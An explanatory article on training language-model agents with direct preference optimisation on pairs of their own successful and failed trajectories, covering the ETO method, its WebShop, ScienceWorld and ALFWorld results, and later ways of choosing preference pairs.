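# Training language-model agents with DPO on their own successful and failed trajectories: ETO and later methods

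## Background: agents, trajectories and direct preference optimisation

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing actions, such as a search query or a click, and reading the result of each before issuing the next. Developers usually begin by training the model to copy someone else's successful attempts. This leaves the agent's own failures unused, although they show which mistakes it tends to make. Developers can use these failures with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training loss that researchers first developed for human judgements between two pieces of text. The agent attempts tasks, the environment scores the attempts, and a better and a worse attempt at the same task form a training pair. After training on these pairs, the agent makes new attempts and the cycle repeats. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) established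 this approach with a method called Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO).

### Agent tasks and trajectories

An agent task starts with an instruction. The agent produces an action, the environment returns an observation, and the two alternate until the task ends or the agent runs out of steps. The environment then gives a final score between 0 and 1, called the outcome reward.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online store. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles, suitable for rainy weather, for under 90 dollars. The agent types a query into the search page, opens a product from the results, selects a colour and presses the Buy button, which ends the attempt. The store keeps a hidden list of four requirements for this purchase: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price limit. The reward is the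 fraction of these that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that lowers the score for products of the wrong type. An agent that buys a suitable shoe but doesn't select the colour scores 3/4, or 1/2 if the sole is also wrong.

The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, and the run that produces it is a rollout. In the notation of Song and colleagues, a trajectory is

$$e = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{n-1}, a_n),$$

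where $u$ is the instruction, $a_j$ the agent's $j$-th action (with any reasoning the model writes before it) and $o_j$ the observation that follows. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model itself, with parameters $\theta$. It gives each possible next action a probability that depends on everything so far, and the probability of the whole trajectory is the product over turns:

$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1}).$$

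The environment produces the observations, so they appear only to the right of the bar and the product has no factors for them. Each action is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words). In practice, the training code adds up the log-probabilities of the action tokens and masks out all other tokens. The product shrinks quickly as the trajectory gets longer. If the model gives every action a probability of 0.9, a five-action trajectory has probability 0.59 and a fourteen-action one has probability 0.23.

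Those two lengths are close to the averages for successful demonstrations in WebShop and ScienceWorld, two of the three environments in which Song and colleagues tested ETO. WebShop has about 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions, and its reward is graded, as in the sneaker example. ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), is a text simulation with 30 kinds of elementary-school science task, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. Its reward is also graded and rises with each subgoal the agent meets. The third environment, ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), gives the agent six types of household chore in text, such as heating a potato and putting it on the countertop. Its reward is binary, with 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything less. Researchers were still using ScienceWorld and ALFWorld in September 2026, for instance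 in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026).

### Imitation and compounding errors

An expert trajectory is a successful one from a stronger model, a scripted policy or a person. ScienceWorld comes with hand-coded solvers for all its tasks, and the WebShop team collected over 1,600 human demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which in this setting also goes by the name of behavioural cloning, adjusts the model so that the experts' actions become more probable. Its loss over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of expert trajectories is

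$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,e)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1}) \right].$$

The model trains only on situations that experts reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyse the consequences in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and the imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, measured on the states the expert visits. If errors did not affect later steps, we would expect $T\epsilon$ of them. But a single error can put the agent in a state absent from its training data, where it has not learned what to do and may keep erring until the task ends. An early error can therefore lead to errors on nearly all $T$ steps, and the expected total can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1%, that bound is a quarter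 of a mistake over five steps and almost two mistakes over fourteen.

This is a worst case. How close a real agent comes to it depends on how easily mistakes can be undone in the environment and whether the agent knows how to undo them. In WebShop, an agent that opens the wrong product page can recover in a click or two if it has learned to go back, but it can't undo buying the wrong product. An agent trained only on demonstrations without mistakes learns little about going back.

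*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) makes a related criticism of SFT, which would apply even in states the expert did visit. SFT gives the model the expert's action but doesn't contrast it with the wrong action the model would have chosen there. If the agent tends to press Buy before it selects a colour, SFT makes that mistake less likely only as a by-product of making the right click more likely.

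Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to address the first problem. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and training resumes on all the data collected so far. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss, the learner's extra loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. Shridhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of imitation by training identical agents on equal numbers of episodes in ALFWorld's text environment, then testing them in a visual simulator of the same chores. The DAgger agent completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in new ones, compared with 6% and 5% for the agent trained only on demonstrations. The switch from text to images partly explains the low scores, but it applied equally to both agents.

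DAgger's weakness is that it needs an expert available for any state the learner may reach, which can be expensive unless the expert is a scripted solver rather than a person or a large commercial model. Like DAgger, ETO trains the learner on states it reaches itself, but it needs only existing demonstrations and a score at the end of each attempt.

### Learning from the agent's own attempts

ETO also builds on self-training, in which a model generates its own training examples and a filter removes the bad ones. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called a simple version of this rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They took a model that had already gone through SFT on school mathematics problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, kept the correct ones that used different equations, and fine-tuned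 the original pretrained model on the enlarged set. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters, but did not improve for one with 33 billion. RFT helps by adding varied correct solutions, and the larger model produced fewer of these, with 2.8 distinct solutions per problem against 5.3 for the smaller model, even though it solved the training problems more often.

For agents, the filter is the outcome reward. RFT adds the agent's successful trajectories to the expert ones and discards the failures. Repeating the sampling, filtering and retraining makes this iterated self-training. ETO repeats a similar cycle but also trains on the failures.

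Reinforcement learning also uses failures. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), collects fresh attempts with the current policy and raises or lowers each action's probability according to its estimated advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than a second, learned model predicted. PPO also clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move far in a single update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of attempts at the same prompt instead of using a second model. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Dropping the second model saves memory, but GRPO needs many samples per prompt (64 in DeepSeekMath's training run).

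### Direct preference optimisation for a single response

Both algorithms have to generate new attempts throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the same objective can be optimised using a fixed set of comparisons. Their derivation covers a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$, without an environment.

It begins with the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used. The policy should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training:

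$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The quantity inside its brackets, the log-ratio of a response, appears in every later formula.

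The next step is to find the policy that solves this problem. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

Rearranging the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. This formula is hard to use directly because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

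It is useful in reverse, though. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The third ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference in their rewards:

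$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

Now substitute the expression for the reward. Winner and loser answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The intractable sum has gone. What remains involves only probabilities that a language model can compute, and fitting the policy $\pi_\theta$ to the observed preferences by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

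$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of a response under the model in training.

Training starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. Each gradient step then pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. The push is strong on pairs the model ranks incorrectly and weak on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

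The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for departing from the reference policy. Take two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely, with rewards 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives the better one 73% of their joint probability; at $\beta = 0.5$ it gives 88%, and at $\beta = 0.1$ practically all of it. In the loss, a smaller $\beta$ means the gap between the two log-ratios must grow larger before the gradient fades, so the model moves further from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

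On that summarisation task, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. These experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters and covered only single pieces of text. To apply the loss to agents, ETO replaces $x$ with the instruction $u$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ with whole trajectories. The trajectory with the higher outcome reward is the winner, so no human judge is needed. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the cancellation of $Z$ does not carry over so simply to many turns.

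### On-policy and off-policy data

Training data are on-policy if the current model generated them, and off-policy if they came from another source, such as an expert or an earlier version of the same model. PPO and GRPO train on data that are on-policy or very nearly so. In their basic forms, RFT and DPO sample once from the SFT model and train on that fixed dataset, which becomes increasingly off-policy as the model changes.

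*DeepSeekMath* tests how much this drift affects performance. It compares two ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics: ordinary RFT and an online variant that samples from the current model throughout training. The two performed similarly at first, as expected, because the current model is still nearly the same as the SFT model early in training. The online variant was clearly better later. The experiment used single answers to mathematics questions, so it does not show how large the effect is for agents, whose early actions also determine which states they encounter.

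ETO falls between on-policy and off-policy training. At the start of each round, the agent's own trajectories come from the model that is about to train on them. They become more off-policy as the model is updated, and the agent collects new ones in the next round. Many pairs match one of these trajectories with an expert trajectory, which is off-policy throughout.

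## The ETO procedure and its first results

Song and colleagues presented ETO in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The method starts with SFT, then alternates between exploration and training.

### The algorithm

1. Train the model by SFT on a set of expert trajectories, one for each training task.
2. Make two copies of the current model. One copy will explore, and the other will serve as the frozen reference policy for this round.
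3. Let the exploring copy attempt every training task once, and record the outcome rewards.
4. Compare each reward with the expert's reward on the same task. The higher-scoring trajectory becomes the winner and the lower-scoring one the loser. If the rewards are equal, discard the pair.
5. Train the model on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Stop, or return to step 2 with the newly trained model.

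Step 5 uses the single-response DPO loss unchanged, with whole trajectories in place of responses.

The expert trajectories come from hand-coded solvers for ScienceWorld and human-annotated examples for ALFWorld. For WebShop, Song and colleagues supplemented the human demonstrations with GPT-4 runs that scored above 0.7. All the trajectories follow the ReAct format, in which the agent writes brief reasoning before each action. The original demonstrations lacked this reasoning, so GPT-4 added it afterwards. The SFT step matters a good deal, since on WebShop preference training alone made the untuned model worse.

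In each round of ETO, exploration finishes before training begins. Song and colleagues chose this design over online reinforcement learning, which they considered unstable and inefficient for language-model agents. Their released code runs several copies of the agent on the tasks in parallel, then builds a file of pairs. Each entry contains a prompt, a chosen continuation and a rejected one, and a continuation can span many turns. The rest of the round doesn't use the environment.

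### An invented task, followed through two rounds

Suppose a WebShop instruction asks for a battery-powered, dimmable desk lamp in white, 12 inches tall, for under 40 dollars. The store's hidden list has five entries: two attributes (battery-powered, dimmable), two options (white, 12-inch) and the price limit. Each entry that the purchase satisfies adds 0.2 to the reward, provided the product is a desk lamp.

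The expert trajectory has five actions: search for "dimmable battery desk lamp", open a $34 lamp, click white, click 12-inch, and press Buy. It receives a reward of 1.0. After SFT, the agent searches for "white 12 inch lamp with battery" and opens the same product. The product title includes the colour and height, so the agent presses Buy without clicking either option and receives a reward of 0.6.

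The ETO paper gives a similar real example. The instruction asked for a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc". The SFT agent found a suitable product, wrote that it didn't need to check the options because the item was already a three-piece set, and bought it for a reward of 0.5. The agent trained with ETO opened the same product, clicked the "3pcs" option before buying, and earned a reward of 1.0.

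In the lamp example, the two rewards differ, so the trajectories form a pair, with the expert's as the winner. The loss on this pair starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. If, later in training, the winner's log-probability has risen by 2 and the loser's has fallen by 8, the gap between the log-ratios is 10, which $\beta = 0.1$ scales to 1. The loss is then 0.31, and the weight on its gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27.

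In the second round, the retrained agent tries the task again. This time it clicks white but not the height, and earns 0.8. That is better than 0.6, but ETO compares the attempt only with the expert's, so it becomes the loser of a new pair. If the agent had clicked both options, it would have tied with the expert at 1.0, and the task would have produced no pair that round.

The expert trajectory isn't always the preferred one in a pair. GPT-4's runs only had to score above 0.7, so the expert trajectory for the lamp might have earned 0.8, and an agent trajectory that earned 1.0 would then be preferred. If both had earned 0.8, ETO would drop the pair even though neither purchase met the whole instruction. ALFWorld's reward is binary, so every pair there sets an expert success against an agent failure. Song and colleagues speak of "failure-success" pairs throughout, but in WebShop and ScienceWorld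 the "failure" may be nearly right. The loss also ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards, so a pair with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 counts as much as a pair with 1.0 and 0.

Resetting the reference policy after each round allows changes from the original SFT model to accumulate. In round two, DPO penalises departures from the model as it stood at the end of round one, rather than from the SFT model, and both log-ratios start again from zero. Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO instead keeps the SFT model as the reference policy throughout, while the agent supplies fresh wrong actions each round.

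### Settings

The main experiments use Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023.

| Environment | Training tasks | Test tasks, seen | Test tasks, unseen | ETO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1,938 | 200 | none | 2 |
| ScienceWorld | 1,483 | 194 | 241 | 2 |
| ALFWorld | 3,321 | 140 | 134 | 1 |

"Seen" test tasks are new tasks in familiar settings. "Unseen" tasks differ more from the training data. For example, a ScienceWorld agent that learned to boil water may have to boil lead. Song and colleagues left out two ScienceWorld task types because their solutions were too long.

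SFT runs for three epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 64 trajectories. Each round of DPO also runs for three epochs, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, batches of 32 pairs and $\beta = 0.1$. Song and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.5 only in a variant that compares single actions, where training was less stable.

ETO involves little training by current standards. With one attempt per task, a WebShop round yields at most 1,938 pairs, enough for about 180 gradient updates over the three epochs. All the experiments ran on eight A100 GPUs.

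At test time, each agent's prompt contains one worked example. The agent makes one attempt at each task, and its output is deterministic because it always chooses the most probable next token.

### Main results

The scores below are average rewards on the test tasks, multiplied by 100. All five methods start from the same Llama-2-7B-Chat model after SFT.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
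|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Best-of-10 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO has the highest score in every column. It beats SFT by 4.3 points on WebShop, by 6.4 on seen and 12.0 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, and by 8.6 on seen and 5.2 on unseen ALFWorld tasks. Points are safer to quote than the paper's percentages, which are inconsistent. Song and colleagues report a WebShop gain of 8%, but the scores in their table give 6.8%, and they report the gain on unseen ScienceWorld tasks as 22% in one place and 20% in another.

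In the best-of-10 baseline, the SFT agent attempts each test task ten times without further training, and only the attempt with the highest reward counts. Choosing attempts by their true reward is an advantage that an agent in real use wouldn't have, yet ETO beats this baseline with one attempt. The baseline may be weaker than it sounds, though, because ten attempts raised the SFT agent's WebShop score by only 0.7 points, perhaps because the attempts were nearly the same.

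The comparison with RFT tests more directly whether failures are worth training on, because RFT discards them. RFT scored 0.5 to 4.2 points higher than SFT in four columns and 0.8 points lower on unseen ALFWorld. ETO scored 2.2 to 10.7 points higher than RFT. ETO's extra round could account for some of that lead on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but not on ALFWorld, where ETO ran for only one round and led by about 6 points.

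PPO slightly improved the score on WebShop but sharply lowered it on ALFWorld, from 60.0 to 22.1 on seen tasks. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the instability of reinforcement learning, made worse by a binary reward. Other researchers have since obtained far better results from PPO on ALFWorld, so the low score may be due to this particular implementation.

GPT-4, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 63.2 on WebShop, 64.4 on unseen ScienceWorld and 38.1 on unseen ALFWorld. The ETO agent scored higher on all three, though only by 0.6 points on unseen ScienceWorld. On WebShop, the small model learned partly from GPT-4's own runs, but it could still overtake GPT-4 because the 0.7 threshold had removed the bad ones.

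### How much weight the gains can bear

Average reward includes partial credit, but WebShop's success rate counts only attempts with a reward of exactly 1. ETO raised that rate from 33.0% to 37.5%, or from 66 to 75 of the 200 test tasks. The trained agent still missed some part of the instruction in more than 60% of its purchases.

The choice of measure matters most for the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, which have the largest gain in the table. Their average reward rose by 12.0 points, but their success rate rose by only 4.7 points, from 73.5% to 78.2%. ScienceWorld counts an attempt as successful when the environment reaches a certain state, which can happen with a reward below 1. Most of the 12-point gain therefore seems to come from higher scores per attempt rather than more successes.

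The test sets are also small. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, the rise in success rate from 67.2% to 72.4% is seven more completed tasks out of 134. The standard error at that sample size is about 4 percentage points, and the table gives a single figure per cell without error bars, so this result would not be convincing on its own.

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024), a follow-up that Song co-wrote, uses the same ETO scores for WebShop and ALFWorld and describes them as the best across all rounds. If Song and colleagues used test scores to pick the best round, the published gains are somewhat too high. The effect is probably modest because there were at most a few rounds, but the choice mattered on ALFWorld, where scores fell below SFT's after the first round.

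The strongest reason to believe that the improvement is real is that it recurs. ETO beat SFT in all five columns with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and again in all six comparisons that Song and colleagues made with two other base models:

| Base model | WebShop, SFT to ETO | ScienceWorld seen, SFT to ETO | ScienceWorld unseen, SFT to ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 63.1 to 67.4 | 67.4 to 73.8 | 53.0 to 65.0 |
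| Llama-2-13B | 66.3 to 70.7 | 68.1 to 71.4 | 57.6 to 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1 to 66.2 | 63.8 to 68.5 | 52.2 to 62.5 |

The gain on unseen ScienceWorld tasks is at least 10 points for each model. Song and colleagues also infer that ETO helps weaker agents more, because the 13-billion-parameter model gained less than the 7-billion one. The evidence for this is thin, because the larger model gained less only on ScienceWorld. On WebShop it gained 4.4 points and the smaller one 4.3. The results for Mistral-7B, which had the lowest SFT scores of the three, are also mixed, since it gained the most on WebShop but less than Llama-2-7B on ScienceWorld. Mistral-7B was generally considered the most capable of these models, and Song and colleagues conclude that general ability is a poor guide to how well a model will perform as an agent after training.

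### The scores as history

All of these figures date from 2024, and newer base models have since surpassed them without ETO. Zhou, Li and Zeng (2026), in *Token-level Advantage Policy Optimization from Negative Feedback in Multi-Turn Agents*, list the original ETO results beside those of Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model with 4 billion parameters. After SFT alone, Qwen3-4B scores 68.7 on WebShop, 69.5 on unseen ScienceWorld and 72.8 on unseen ALFWorld. It beats the ETO agent on all three, and in the table's other two columns. DPO on pairs of successes and failures then adds 5.6, 8.1 and 8.5 points on those three test sets, so preference pairs can still help a better base model, although RFT helped this one more.

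The best results are now much higher. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, used online reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model about the size of ETO's. Their agent completes 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.6% of WebShop tasks. The human experts whom Yao and colleagues tested on WebShop in 2022 completed 59.6%. The base models and test conditions differ too much for these numbers to rank the training methods. The rows of the 2024 table can still be compared with each other because they share a base model and test tasks.

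### Does ETO need fewer steps?

Song and colleagues also claim that ETO makes agents more efficient, meaning that they reach higher rewards in fewer actions. As evidence, they plot ScienceWorld's subgoal scores against the number of steps taken on selected test tasks by the SFT agent, the ETO agent and an oracle that follows the solver's route. The ETO agent's score generally rises sooner than the SFT agent's. On two of the tasks, it reaches 100 before the oracle's does, which is possible because the solver searches by rules of thumb and may not find the shortest route.

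These are individual cases, with no average over the test set. Better evidence that an agent needs fewer steps per task would be a figure such as the average number of interactions per completed task, which *MCTS-EP* (2025) reports for ALFWorld. The plots also don't separate speed from success rate. An agent that fails a task never reaches a high score, so an agent that succeeds more often will tend to have a steeper curve even if it works no faster.

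In both worked examples in the paper's appendix, the ETO agent took more steps than the SFT agent. It bought a hair treatment in four actions, compared with the SFT agent's three, and the extra click earned it the full reward. In a ScienceWorld task, the agent had to find an animal, focus on it and move it to a yellow box in the bedroom. The SFT agent looked around the living room twice and then focused on a finger painting, although it had just reasoned that the painting was not the target. It scored 0 after three actions. The ETO agent went outside, found a frog egg and carried it to the box, scoring 1.0 after seven actions.

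One would expect this from the way ETO builds its pairs. The outcome reward doesn't fall as an attempt gets longer, so a shorter attempt is preferred only if it scores higher. ETO may still cut some wasted actions, such as looking around the same room twice. On some ScienceWorld tasks, the ETO agent has a higher score than the SFT agent after the same number of steps, but this doesn't show that ETO is more efficient in general.

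### Limitations that Song and colleagues state

ETO assumes that the agent in a failed trajectory went wrong from its first action. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since an agent may act sensibly for several steps before making a mistake.

In the lamp purchase, the agent searched reasonably and opened the right product. Its only error was to press Buy too early. DPO nevertheless lowers the probability of the whole losing trajectory relative to the winner's. If the two trajectories had begun with the same words, the shared opening would have contributed equally to both log-ratios and cancelled out. But the agent phrased its query differently from the expert, so training penalizes a good query along with the premature purchase. The later the mistake comes in an attempt, the more sound actions can be penalized with it.

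Song and colleagues would prefer to find the first bad action and collect an expert continuation from that point. Most environments don't identify that action, because they score only the finished attempt or the subgoals it has met. They suggest using GPT-4 to look for the mistake. Their own simpler variant, which judged single actions by the final reward, did worse than training on pairs of whole trajectories. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* used step-by-step feedback more successfully, raising the WebShop score from ETO's 67.4 to 71.3.

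The other limitation they name is specialisation. They trained and tested each ETO agent in a single environment, so the experiments don't show whether one agent could learn to shop, run science experiments and do household chores by the same procedure, or whether what it learned from its mistakes in one environment would carry over to another.

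## Choosing the winning and losing trajectories

In ETO, the agent attempts each task once, and the DPO loss compares that attempt with the expert's. Later methods change where the winning trajectory comes from, how many attempts the agent makes, and which pairs are used for training. These choices determine how many pairs each round produces and which mistakes the agent can learn to correct from them.

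### Expert pairing and self-pairing

Expert pairing matches an expert trajectory with one of the agent's own. Self-pairing matches two of the agent's own attempts at the same task.

Expert pairing guarantees a good trajectory even on tasks the agent can't yet solve. *SimpleDeepSearcher* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions by searching the web, uses it to pass skill from a 32-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model wrote the winners and the smaller one wrote the losers. The winner in each pair had to pass a set of checks on format and reasoning that the loser failed, which left about 875 pairs.

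The drawback is that the expert and the agent can also differ in style. If the expert writes longer reasoning or formats its actions differently, the model can lower the DPO loss by copying that style without making better decisions. Chen and Yuille describe this problem for pairs of single actions. They rewrite both actions of a pair in the same randomly chosen format, so that only the decision differs. Without this rewriting, their 2-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell by 3 points on the original tasks and by 9 points on versions altered by changes such as renaming tools.

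Two attempts by the same agent tend to share a style, so self-pairing has less of this problem. It also needs no expert. But the agent has to produce both a better and a worse attempt, which it may not do.

Expert pairing also requires a rule for when the agent beats the expert. ETO makes the agent's trajectory the winner, while *FinTrace* (2026), which covers financial tasks that involve many tool calls, discards these cases. It uses a language model to compare each of the agent's trajectories with a reference trajectory, presenting the two in random order because such judges can favour one position over the other. It then trains only on the pairs in which the reference wins. This rule removes cases where the judge wrongly prefers the agent's trajectory, but also those where the agent found a better way.

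### How many tasks give a pair

The pair yield is the share of tasks that give a usable pair in one round. When the reward is binary, it depends on $p$, the agent's probability of success on a task. Expert pairing with one attempt and a successful expert gives a pair whenever the agent fails:

$$Y_{\text{expert}} = 1 - p.$$

Self-pairing with $k$ attempts gives a pair unless all of them succeed, which has probability $p^k$ if the attempts are independent, or all of them fail, which has probability $(1-p)^k$:

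$$Y_{\text{self}} = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

| Pairing | Hard task, $p = 0.05$ | Medium task, $p = 0.6$ | Easy task, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 1 attempt | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Self, 2 attempts | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Self, 4 attempts | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Self, 8 attempts | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Self, 16 attempts | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Self-pairing needs both a success and a failure, so it often produces no pair when a task is very hard or very easy. On the hard task, all four attempts fail 81% of the time, and on the easy task, all four succeed 66% of the time. Expert pairing needs only a failure, so it runs short of pairs only on easy tasks, where there is little left to learn. It is most productive on hard tasks, where self-pairing is weakest, so a developer with some demonstrations could use them for the tasks on which every attempt fails.

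The agent's average success rate isn't enough to predict the yield of self-pairing. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time. If it has a 60% chance on every task, four attempts per task give a pair on 84% of tasks. If it always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it produces no pairs, however many attempts it makes. Expert pairing with one attempt per task gives a pair on 40% of tasks in both cases.

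GRPO has the same problem, since every attempt's advantage is zero when all attempts in a group get the same reward. Chen and Yuille think this explains GRPO's weaker results on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, where all four attempts in a group often had the same label.

Graded rewards can produce more pairs than binary rewards because two imperfect attempts can still earn different rewards. If $q_r$ is the probability that an attempt earns reward $r$, self-pairing over $k$ attempts yields a pair with probability $1 - \sum_r q_r^k$. For example, an agent might never complete the lamp purchase but earn 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. With four attempts, it would yield a pair 87.5% of the time under graded rewards and never under a binary reward.

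Sampling more attempts per task yields more pairs, but the extra pairs may not improve the model much. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems using self-pairing and several rounds of DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, going from 2 to 16 attempts per problem roughly tripled the number of pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, but average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose only from 56.7% to 57.8%. When the training set was fixed at 5,000 pairs, Llama's accuracy stayed between 21.3% and 21.4% regardless of the number of attempts. These experiments used single answers rather than agent trajectories, but agent trajectories take more resources to collect, so collecting sixteen per task would need stronger justification than these results provide.

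### Sampling attempts and selecting pairs

Self-pairing depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how often the model departs from its most probable next token. At temperature 0 it never does, so repeated attempts in a deterministic environment are identical and yield no pairs, however large $k$ is. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied but probably also makes more of them incoherent. Song and colleagues used 1.0 when they tried self-pairing. Expert pairing does not need varied attempts at the same task, so it works at any temperature.

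The next choice is how large a difference in reward to require. ETO accepts any difference, and so does *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains web research agents, but the two methods score trajectories differently. WebShop computes its reward by a fixed rule, so 0.8 is better than 0.6 by that rule. In *OffSeeker*, a language model grades each trajectory for qualities such as logical consistency and factual correctness, and these grades are noisy. If the noise in each grade has a standard deviation of 0.1, two attempts whose true scores differ by 0.1 would be ranked in the wrong order 24% of the time. With a true difference of 0.3, that falls below 2%. A minimum gap therefore makes sense with a noisy grader, although it leaves fewer pairs to train on. With an exact rule, it could do harm, since close scores often come from attempts that differ in one instructive detail, like the agent that clicked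 white but left out the height.

If $s$ of $k$ attempts at a task succeed, there are $s(k-s)$ ways to pair a success with a failure. Eight attempts give 16 pairs when half succeed but only 7 when one does, so tasks of medium difficulty would dominate the training data if every pair were used. Most methods limit the number of pairs per task. *OffSeeker* pairs each of the two best trajectories for a task with each of the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after ties were removed.

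Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, was far more selective and kept only 161 pairs. Tang's agent handles customer-service requests in tau2-bench, a benchmark with 375 tasks. Each pair consists of one action from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt, taken at the point where the two attempts diverge. Tang kept at most five pairs per task and dropped every failure on a task the agent had never solved. One of the two methods for finding pairs also discarded those whose actions had more than 80% of their text in common.

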